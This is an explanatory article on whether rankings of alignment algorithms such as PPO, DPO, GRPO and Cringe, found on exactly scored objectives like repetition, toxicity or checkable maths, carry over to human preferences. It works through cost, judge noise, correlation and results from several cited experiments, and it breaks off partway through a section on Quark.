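# Do rankings of alignment algorithms on exactly measured objectives hold for human preferences?

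## Exact objectives, fuzzy objectives and what it means for a ranking to transfer

An alignment algorithm changes a language model's behaviour using feedback, often about which of two answers is better. Anyone who trains a model has to choose among many such algorithms. The direct test would be to train the same model with each one and ask people which results they prefer. Researchers often start with an easier test, where they give every algorithm a goal that a program can score, such as writing text without repeated phrases, and see which scores best. They hope the same algorithm will also do best when the goal is what people want from an assistant, which no formula captures.

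An objective is exact if a program computes its score the same way every time and that score is, by definition, the goal. A fuzzy objective is defined by people's judgement, which researchers can sample or approximate but cannot compute. A ranking of methods transfers if the order found on one objective still holds when researchers train the same methods afresh on another. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some treat exact tests as a fair guide to the order on other objectives, some think the order depends on the objective, and some doubt that methods have a stable order at all.

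Cost is the main reason to start with a program. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports paying crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and $242 each time people evaluated one finished model on 805 instructions. At that rate, one round of human evaluation for thirty models (six methods with five settings each) would have cost more than $7,000. Prices have not fallen since. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts one human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one comparison by an AI model at less than a cent. He also writes that a typical contract delivers human data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that buyers discard much of the early data.

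Human judgements are also noisy. Dubois and colleagues found that one crowdworker's choice matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This noise can easily reverse the ranking of two methods of similar quality. A program that counts repeated phrases has no such noise, although results still vary between training runs.

### From comparisons to a trained model

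Most methods belong to a common pipeline, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model on example answers. The SFT model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score r, by minimizing

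loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two hidden scores (the Bradley–Terry model). A difference of 0 means a 50% chance and a difference of 2 about 88%.

In the third step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training tries to maximize

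average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ SFT model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences and is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A method that optimizes the score too hard can raise it while the answers get worse, which is known as over-optimization.

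Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic way to carry out the third step. It works online, learning from answers the current model has just generated. PPO makes well-scored answers more likely and badly scored ones less likely, in small steps. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it tracks the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled the answer, and it stops pushing once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction. With a limit of 0.2, a token in a good answer gets no further boost after becoming 1.2 times as likely. PPO also trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and uses that prediction to decide which answers count as well scored.

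Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the additional network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with its group, using a formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

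Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result about the objective above. The model that maximizes it gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Solving for r gives the reward as β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

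loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. The original form of DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand.

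In theory, then, PPO and DPO have the same optimum. Any gap between them in an experiment must come from the data, the reward model or the course of training, all of which can differ between tasks.

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The SFT model generates n answers, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. Dubois and colleagues used n = 1,024 by default. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the best-of-n outputs, so that a single sample comes closer to the answer best-of-n would have selected. In reward conditioning, which is simpler, developers label each training text as good or bad, then prompt the trained model with the good label.

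Current recipes are longer than this pipeline. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, with large stages of reinforcement learning on maths and code alongside the stages that use preferences. Developers therefore train the same model on both exact and fuzzy objectives, and must choose a method for each.

### How exact the exact objectives are

A program that measures an exact objective can be used in training in two ways: its score can serve directly as the reward, or it can replace the annotator and label pairs of answers. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* to compare DPO with their own method, Pairwise Cringe. They had a small model, GPT-2 Medium, write two continuations of the same text, one with ordinary decoding and one with decoding that forbids repeats. Wherever the ordinary continuation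 repeated a three-word sequence, they marked it as rejected, which gave 49,285 pairs without human labour.

Repetition is the purest case, because the score is a count. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured it as

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Take the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat down", and treat each word as one token. Its eleven words contain nine 3-grams. "The cat sat" occurs twice, so eight of the nine are different, and repetition is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. With 4-grams the same text scores zero, since "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat down" differ in the last word. Xu and colleagues counted repeats per response instead of taking a share, and they included 3-grams that had already occurred in the prompt. Even a pure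 count therefore involves choices, though once somebody has made them the score is beyond dispute.

Repetition is common enough in model outputs to make a good test. In the experiments of Welleck and colleagues, 43% of n-grams were repeats when a model always chose the most likely next token, compared with 0.5% in human text. Xu and colleagues found about 15 repeats per response from their fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.9 in human responses. They also used a word-overlap score to compare outputs with human-written continuations and check whether quality had suffered. This check is needed because a model can reach zero repetition by writing almost nothing. An exact objective rarely covers everything people want from the text, so the KL penalty or another measurement has to cover the rest.

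Toxic keywords are a slightly fuzzier objective. They can be counted exactly, but the count depends on the list. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) compiled lists of 3,390 entries for English, 247 for German and 133 for Hindi, so a count of zero means much less in Hindi than in English. Keywords also match innocent uses of the listed words. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points this out about a widely used web corpus whose makers had filtered it with a list of insults and slurs.

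A sentiment or toxicity classifier is a trained model that estimates, for example, the probability that readers would find a text toxic. Its output is an exact objective only if the experimenter defines that output as the goal. If the goal is less offensive text, the output is an estimate and can be wrong. The best-known toxicity classifier, Perspective API, was trained on labelled online comments. Welbl and colleagues stress that its scores express confidence rather than severity, so a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more offensive. Perspective API was also not built for text written by language models.

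A hosted classifier's scores can change over time. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) notes this about Perspective, and reports the same relative results after repeating its evaluation with a classifier whose weights are public. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to score a new method with Perspective to compare it with the methods in an older ranking.

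Gold reward models are large reward models that researchers treat as the truth in place of people. They are also exact only because researchers define them that way, but they imitate a much broader goal. A researcher can query a gold model without limit and know the "true" score of every output, but must assume that the model errs the way people do.

Checkable maths answers differ from all of these because the score nearly matches what the user wants, which is the right answer. Avoiding repeated 3-grams, by contrast, is rarely all that a user wants. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a verifier returns 1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on these scores. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right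 number also scores 1.

### Scoring what people prefer

The usual measure for a fuzzy objective is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's output to that of a fixed reference model. Dubois and colleagues used Davinci003, an OpenAI model, as the reference, so a win rate of 50% meant that the judge preferred the two models' outputs equally often. Win rates are comparable only when they are based on the same reference model, prompts and judge. They also don't measure how much better the winning output is, so a method that improves most answers slightly can outscore one that greatly improves a few.

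The judge may be a person or a language model. A prompted language model is called an LLM judge when it compares outputs in an evaluation, and a simulated annotator when it supplies comparisons for training. AlpacaFarm used both. Its evaluator, which drew on 13 combinations of model and prompt, agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person. It cost $12 per thousand comparisons instead of $300. For training labels, AlpacaFarm reversed a quarter of the simulated choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators.

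Annotators with similar agreement rates can make different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse. The difference matters for ranking methods because adding prompts reduces noise but not bias, which favours whichever method produces what the judge likes. Length is the obvious candidate for such a bias. In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's outputs averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer outputs, so using human judges does not remove this bias.

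### Changing the judge, changing the goal

Experiments described as comparing an automatic score with human preference can test different things. In one, people instead of a classifier rate how toxic the text is, so the judge changes but the goal stays the same. In another, the goal itself changes, and methods that researchers first compared on low toxicity now have to produce generally helpful answers. Success in the first experiment shows that the classifier is a usable measure of toxicity, but not whether the best method for reducing toxicity is also the best for helpfulness.

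Welbl and colleagues ran the first kind of test. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, by steering its internal state as it generated text, by drawing up to four samples and keeping an acceptable one (a relative of best-of-n), and by combining these methods. The Perspective classifier scored the outputs, and at least three annotators rated each text in a subset. Welbl and colleagues found a "largely monotonic" relation between the models' average human ratings and average classifier scores, so the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order.

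Agreement on single texts was much worse. After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. Many merely mentioned an identity group. Of the strongest-filtered model's outputs with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The annotators reached only fair agreement with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). So a judge can be unreliable on individual outputs and still rank methods correctly, as long as its errors affect all the methods about equally. The authors doubted that the automatic scores would keep ranking methods correctly, because the best methods had already brought those scores close to zero and a human reader might not see further reductions as improvements.

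Xu and colleagues first compared their methods on repetition, then used them to train models on AlpacaFarm's human comparisons and measured general instruction-following. They also replaced the starting model, GPT-2 Medium, with the much larger LLaMA 7B and used an LLM judge for the final scoring. If the ranking had changed, the new goal would have been only one of the possible causes.

A second distinction is between transferring a ranking and transferring a trained model. To test whether a ranking transfers, researchers who find that PPO beats SFT in one setting train PPO anew in the other and check whether it wins again. Transferring a trained model is harder, because the model keeps everything it learned from the first objective, including errors. AlpacaFarm illustrates the difference. Under simulated training and simulated judges, PPO had a win rate of 46.8% and the SFT model 36.7%.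 When PPO was trained on human comparisons and judged by people, it reached 55%, against 44% for SFT, so the order held. But when people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated comparisons, its win rate was only 43%, a point below the SFT model it had started from. Training on a single, more consistent GPT-4 annotator gave 50%. The simulation was thus good for choosing a method but poor at producing a model to deploy, and a trained model's failure to transfer is no evidence against the transfer of a ranking.

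| Comparison | What changes | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Judge: people replace Perspective | The same models |
| Dubois and colleagues, main test | Judge and source of training labels: people replace language models | Each method retrained |
| Dubois and colleagues, deployment test | Judge: people replace language models | Models carried over from simulation |
| Xu and colleagues | Goal: instruction-following replaces low repetition; larger starting model | Each method retrained |

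### When two rankings agree

The usual summary of agreement is the Spearman correlation. Give each method its rank on both objectives, take the difference d between its two ranks, and compute

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. (With tied ranks the formula needs a correction.) Suppose that an exact objective ranks four methods PPO, DPO, best-of-n, SFT, and that people rank them DPO, PPO, best-of-n, SFT. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the sum of squares is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

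Had people swapped the last two methods instead, the correlation would again be 0.8. The difference matters to somebody choosing a method, because the exact test gave the wrong winner in the first case and the right one in the second. Conversely, some pairs can keep their order when the correlation is low. If people moved PPO from first place to last and left the rest in order, the correlation would be −0.2, although DPO would still beat best-of-n and best-of-n would still beat SFT. Agreement on the whole order, on the winner and on one particular pair are therefore separate claims. A developer who will adopt a single method needs agreement on the winner. Most papers that introduce a method rely on agreement on particular pairs, because they report that the method beats one or two rivals.

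The choice of systems to rank also affects the correlation. Dubois and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings of eleven systems. These ranged from an untuned LLaMA 7B, at 6.5% in the human evaluation, to GPT-4 at 69.8%, and almost any sensible judge would put those two at the ends. Among only the systems the team had trained, the correlation was 0.94. The published win rates cover six such models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94 (1 − 12/210). Two unrelated rankings of four methods would match perfectly one time in 24, so a high correlation over so few methods is weak evidence.

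A swap counts as a reversal only if two methods change places by more than the measurement error. The swap among those six was between SFT on 10,000 examples and SFT on 52,000. People preferred the smaller training set, by 44.3% to 40.7%, and the simulated judges preferred the larger, by 39.2% to 36.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly what 805 prompts allow. If the errors are independent, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the simulated gap is about one standard error and the human gap about one and a half. The same caution applies when the rankings agree. PPO led best-of-n by only 1.8 points in simulation, which was weak evidence of a winner for the human evaluation to confirm.

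## The view that exact tests predict the order

Researchers who start with an exact objective seldom defend the choice at length. One reason Xu and colleagues gave for beginning with repetition was that it "can be measured accurately so it gives us more control". Readers must infer the full argument from how these and other researchers design experiments.

The argument for this view starts with the noise in human evaluations. Suppose one method's true win rate is two points higher than another's. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so about one evaluation in five would rank the worse method higher. Cutting that error to a third takes nine times as many prompts, which at AlpacaFarm's prices means more than $2,000 of human judgements per model. A program can score any number of outputs for almost nothing, and the researcher can spend the savings on repeated training runs,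 which average out the remaining noise.

Exact tests also make it easier to tell why a method lost. When people prefer one model's answers to another's, the losing method may have optimized poorly, its reward model may have misjudged what people like, or the judges may have disliked some habit of style. If a program supplies both the training signal and the final score, poor optimization is almost the only possible explanation. The experimenter can also track the true score throughout training and see whether it rose slowly, stalled, or rose and then fell. A human study usually measures preferences only once, at the end, which makes these failures hard to tell apart.

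Rankings can be expected to transfer to human preferences because the methods maximize average reward minus a KL penalty, and the reward enters only as a number. A reward model trained on human choices can replace a repetition counter without changing a line of PPO, GRPO or DPO. If a method wins because it finds highly scored answers faster, it should win whatever the score measures. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result, that online and offline training on comparisons reach the same solution under ideal conditions (exact optimization, and a language model and reward model that can express the same preferences). They add that a similar argument holds for a reward model trained on right-or-wrong labels. In practice, methods perform differently because of departures from these conditions, such as limited data and limited training, which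 occur with every kind of objective.

The argument is weakest for methods that differ in how well they perform when the reward model is faulty, because a test that trains directly on the exact score has no such faults.

### Pairwise Cringe, from repetition to instructions

Xu and colleagues built their method on an earlier one, Binary Cringe, which learns from answers labelled good or bad. Good answers get ordinary supervised training. For each token of a bad answer, the method samples an alternative from the model's own five likeliest tokens, leaving out the bad one, and minimizes

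loss = −log( exp(s_alternative) / (exp(s_alternative) + exp(s_bad)) )

where s is the model's raw score for a token. The loss is 0.693 when the two tokens score equally and 0.127 when the alternative leads by 2. Simply pushing a bad token down can push rare or poor tokens up, and the named alternative is there to prevent this.

Pairwise Cringe adapts the loss to comparisons by giving each pair a weight:

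margin M = log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)

weight = σ( (b − M) / τ )

loss = weight × ( supervised loss on preferred + α × Cringe loss on rejected )

The weight is a sigmoid gate that falls smoothly as the model learns to favour the preferred answer. With b at 0 and τ at 10, one of the settings Xu and colleagues used, a pair has a weight of 0.5 when the model finds both answers equally likely. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 and rises to 0.88 at −20, so training concentrates on pairs the model still orders wrongly, as DPO does. The gate depends on M, so it has its own gradient, which directly widens the margin. There is no KL penalty.

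The method can run in rounds. After the first round, the model generates four answers to each new prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. Training then restarts from the SFT model, using both the old and new pairs.

In the repetition test, all the methods trained on the automatically labelled pairs, and each trained model then continued unseen text by always choosing the most likely token. DPO and Pairwise Cringe both cut repeats per response from the SFT model's 15.21 to near the human figure of 0.892, and Binary Cringe repeated slightly more than they did. On word overlap, which was the check on quality, Pairwise Cringe scored slightly higher than DPO, and both improved on the SFT model's 0.1165, while Binary Cringe did not.

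For instruction-following, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on AlpacaFarm's human comparisons and used another 20,000 prompts for the second round. The methods ranked in the same order as in the repetition test, with reported win rates of 54.7% for Pairwise Cringe, 50.2% for DPO, 48.5% for PPO and 47.7% for Binary Cringe. The SFT model's win rate was 36.7%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only three methods were in both tests. PPO was missing from the first, so nobody could have predicted its place from repetition scores. Three methods would land in the same order by chance one time in six. Since DPO and Pairwise Cringe had almost tied on repetition, the only firm prediction was that Binary Cringe would come last, and chance alone would get that right one time in three. The second test also used an LLM judge, rather than people, to compare the finished models.

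The headline figures also gave Pairwise Cringe two rounds of training and DPO one. With equal rounds the lead shrinks:

| Method | Win rate after one round | Win rate after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% |

Differences of 1.8 and 1.1 points are within the margin of error for 805 prompts. Xu and colleagues averaged three training runs, but that does not remove the error from the choice of prompts. Binary Cringe's deficit of about six points against Pairwise Cringe is more reliable. Both objectives therefore showed a near-tie at the top and one clearly weaker method at the bottom. This supports the view better than the headline order does, because that order's 4.5-point gap between Pairwise Cringe and DPO had no counterpart on the repetition objective.

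After a single round, however, Binary Cringe had fewer repeats than Pairwise Cringe (1.18 against 1.39), although it was about six points worse at following instructions. A researcher who looked only at this exact score would have picked the wrong method. Word overlap, a measure of general quality, was higher for Pairwise Cringe (0.1236 against 0.1125), and in this case it predicted the later order better than the repeat count that defined the goal.

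### From bandits to preference data

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made a more deliberate attempt to move from exact tests to realistic ones in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compared features that methods share instead of whole methods. One feature is online sampling. Another is what they call a negative gradient, meaning that the training loss explicitly lowers the probability of some answers. DPO has a negative gradient but no online sampling, PPO has both, and supervised training on preferred answers has neither.

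Their simplest setting was a bandit problem, in which a model makes one choice and receives a known reward. The prompt was a single token out of 100 and the answer was ten tokens. The reward for each token peaked at a chosen value and fell on both sides. In one version the peak lay among tokens that the starting model already used often, and in the other among tokens it rarely used. The model had only 0.9 million parameters, so the team could try ten learning rates in every experiment and repeat each experiment with five random seeds, which would be too expensive with human judges.

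The next step used language models and three objectives based on length. Min Length rewarded the shortest answers. Mode Length rewarded answers close to the dataset's average length of 203. Skew Length also rewarded short answers, but the researchers had truncated 95% of the answers in the comparisons to random, mostly short lengths, so the training data differed from the starting model's output. The online methods maximized a reward model learned from comparisons, while the researchers tracked the actual length. This setup includes the imperfect reward model that a purely exact test leaves out, but still measures the true score exactly.

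Tajwar and colleagues reported these results, with uncertainties in brackets. IPO, which they used on the bandits, is closely related to DPO. RWR (reward-weighted regression) is supervised training that gives better-scored answers more weight.

| Method | Bandit reward, peak among rare tokens (higher is better) | Answer length, Min Length (lower is better) | Answer length, Skew Length (lower is better) |
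|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| Online PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| Online RWR | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Online DPO or IPO came first or joint first on all three tests. The order of the other methods varied, even though all three scores are exact. The offline version came last on the bandit and joint first on Min Length. Its lead over PPO on Min Length is smaller than the uncertainty in PPO's score, so the two did not clearly switch places, but the results show that one exact test need not predict the full order on another. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally well.

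Tajwar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often the starting model already produces the best answers. If it often does, almost any method will work. If it rarely does, the method has to move a lot of probability, and online sampling and negative gradients help it do that. Offline supervised training minimizes one form of KL divergence to the ideal model (forward KL), which spreads probability over all good answers. Online methods minimize the reverse form, which quickly concentrates probability on some of them. Suppose the model gives two answers a probability of 0.3 each, and the ideal model would give them 0.5 and 0.05. By their formulas, a small training step on forward KL separates the two log-probabilities by 0.45 times the learning rate, and a step on reverse KL by 0.69 times. Both forms have the same optimum, but training stops before reaching it, so the difference in speed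 matters.

That calculation does not depend on what makes an answer good. This is the most persuasive form of the view because it gives researchers a condition they can check. An exact objective should predict the order on human preferences if its best answers are about as rare under the starting model as the answers people prefer. Tajwar and colleagues argue that human preferences resemble the case where the best answers are rare, since people tend to choose answers much longer than those the starting model usually writes. By the same reasoning, a test like Mode Length would be a poor guide, because it hardly separates the methods.

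The last step used AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, a larger collection of answers from many models. On AlpacaFarm, fresher samples led to higher scores for RWR and for REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. On both datasets, DPO improved on the starting model by much more than supervised training on the preferred answers did. Both findings matched those from the simpler settings. However, the outputs were scored by gold reward models, which imitate human preferences, and not by people. Tajwar and colleagues also did not run online DPO here, though it had performed best on the length tasks. They cited other teams' work as evidence that it does well on realistic tasks.

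The small experiments exposed a failure that a win rate would have hidden. With few prompts, IPO raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. With many prompts, the preferred answers became less likely too, and the freed probability went to answers outside the data. The same happened when the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO on AlpacaFarm. It did not happen with a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, where paired answers differ more. The researchers knew what to look for in a language model because they had found the mechanism in a bandit, which is useful even when the order of methods does not transfer.

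### Checkable maths and open-ended chat

Xu and colleagues changed the starting model along with the goal, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model for both goals in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with checkable answers and, separately, on chat prompts from real users, and compared the same group of methods on both.

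One copy of the model generates answers while another trains on them. The main variable was s, the number of training steps between updates of the generating copy to the other copy's current weights. Online DPO updates the generating copy at every step (s = 1). Offline DPO never updates it, so all the answers come from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updates it, but less often than every step. The team ran GRPO only online, in a version that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

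On maths, a verifier checked the final answers. For DPO, the team paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. The results are percentages of correct answers on three test sets, with standard errors in brackets:

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
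| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO came last among the trained models on every set. The gap is clearest on NuminaMath, where the errors are small. The other four methods were too close to rank.

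For chat, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, and DPO used the best and worst answers as a pair. Two LLM judges then evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (a win rate corrected for answer length) and ArenaHard:

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
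| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The two middle columns may be the wrong way round. Elsewhere in the paper, 62.8 is online DPO's AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as judge. The order of the methods discussed here is the same either way.)

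Offline DPO again came last among the trained models, this time by a wide margin in most columns. Someone who had seen only the maths results would have been right to avoid it for chat. This is the best evidence for the view, because the starting model was the same and the goals were very different.

Maths scores did not predict the order among the rest. Online DPO and GRPO were level on maths, but on chat online DPO led in three of the four columns, by 3.7 to 7.9 points. GRPO led in the fourth, ArenaHard with GPT-4o as judge, by 54.3 to 50.4, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The models were the same in every column, so the order changed because of the benchmark and the judge, and no exact test could have matched it in all four columns.

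Choosing fresh answers over stale ones worked on both maths and chat, but the detailed settings did not carry over. Semi-online DPO with s = 100 scored highest on Math500 and AMC23, though only by margins within the error. On chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found that setting too unstable to use and tried s = 5 and s = 10 instead. For semi-online and online DPO, they also used a KL weight β of 0.1 on maths and 0.01 on chat, and refreshed the reference model in the KL penalty only on maths.

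Maths and chat training also tended to fail in different ways. Maths answers could shrink until accuracy collapsed if the reference model wasn't refreshed, while chat answers tended to grow because the reward model scored longer ones higher. An exact test with a verifier would have revealed the problem in maths but would not have warned of the one in chat.

The trained models transferred badly between chat and maths. The model trained on chat alone with online DPO scored 35.0% on Math500, down from the starting model's 47.4%. The maths-trained model improved only slightly on chat. Online DPO did well on each goal when the team trained a model specifically for it.

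This experiment has no human judges either. It used an LLM-based reward model during training and LLM judges at the end. The standard errors on maths cover only repeated sampling from a finished model, not variation between training runs.

Swamy and colleagues offer a reason why online training should win on goals as different as these. For many problems, checking an answer is simpler than producing one, so it is easier to learn a reward model from comparisons than to learn to produce good answers. Online training then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple reward. In their summarization experiments, they used DPO for both online and offline training to rule out a difference between optimizers. They found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals. If it is right, the ranking of online above offline training should carry over between any goals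 that are much easier to check than to meet, a group that clearly includes maths and may include chat.

### Changing the starting model or the prompts

Work from 2026 treats the advantage of online data as real but conditional. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimization between offline training and full reinforcement learning. Online optimization can correct errors that a fixed set of comparisons would hide, but only among answers that the model produces. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses coverage, roughly how well the training answers represent those that the best model would give. It proves that a sampling scheme worked out entirely before training can secure near-optimal coverage for all later rounds. Offline training therefore varies, and its place in a ranking depends partly on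 who chose the data and how.

A sharper challenge comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They held the method (DPO), the prompts and the source of preference labels fixed, and varied the starting model. In one set of runs the models learned from existing answers by other models, and in the other from their own. The figures are changes in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round:

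| Starting model | Gain from existing answers | Gain from the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT version) | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.16 | −1.60 |

The order for Llama-3 is the opposite of the order for Zephyr, although the goal is the same. The order can also change during training. After one round of training on existing answers, Zephyr gained a further 12.51 points from training on its own answers, compared with 3.00 from training on existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse answers early in training and high-quality answers later, and that a strong model's own answers are high-quality.

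This result is consistent with the idea that the content of the goal matters little, but it limits what we can infer about a large model from an exact test on a small one. When Xu and colleagues moved from GPT-2 Medium to LLaMA 7B, the change of model alone could have altered the order, so the agreement between their two rankings was partly luck or a sign of an unusually large difference between methods. A fair test of transfer needs the same starting model for both objectives, as Lanchantin and colleagues had.

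Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, challenge the claim about content itself. They also kept DPO fixed and compared training on a model's own answers with training on answers from a pool of other models, but they split the AlpacaEval results by type of prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own answers gave a win rate 5.72 points higher on maths prompts and 7.02 higher on coding than training on the pool, but 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 lower on personal recommendations. These opposite effects cancelled out, so the two sources nearly tied over all the prompts, at 27.28% and 27.87%.

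The losses on open-ended prompts are small for such a fine split, since a category of 100 prompts would give each win rate a standard error of roughly four points. Li and Khashabi also made a different comparison from Lanchantin and colleagues, so both results can be true. Li and Khashabi varied whose answers the model learns from, while Lanchantin and colleagues, in their tests on maths and chat, varied how recently the answers were sampled. Because Li and Khashabi sampled the model's own answers only once, before training, both of their versions were offline by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition. If the split by prompt type holds up, though, a researcher who used checkable maths to choose between Li and Khashabi's two sources of data would choose the wrong one for creative writing.

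## The view that the order depends on the objective

The best method may depend on whether the objective is a narrow, reliable score or a broad, learned one. If so, a win on toxicity is little evidence about which method would train the most helpful assistant. Dubois and colleagues drew this lesson from AlpacaFarm, writing that baselines "validated on simpler tasks fall short" of PPO and that researchers therefore need to test methods on realistic instructions. The most fully documented case is Quark, a form of reward conditioning, which beat PPO on toxicity and sentiment in 2022 but finished 11 points behind it in AlpacaFarm a year later.

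### Quark against PPO on classifier scores

In plain reward conditioning, developers label the training texts only once, as good or bad. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, turned this into a repeated process with finer labels. The current model writes continuations of the training prompts, and a program scores each one and adds it to a pool. The program then sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal bins, or quantiles. Each bin has its own label, a new token that goes in front of the prompt. The model trains on samples from every bin to maximize

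log p(text | prompt, bin label) − β × sum over tokens of KL(starting model ‖ trained model)

It then generates new continuations conditioned on the top label, these are added to the pool, and the cycle repeats. The finished model is also conditioned on the top label when it generates text.

With five bins and a pool of 1,000 texts, the best 200 get the top label. As better texts arrive, older ones drop into lower bins, so the top label comes to mean a higher score. Quark doesn't use PPO's additional network or its limit on how much each step can change the model.

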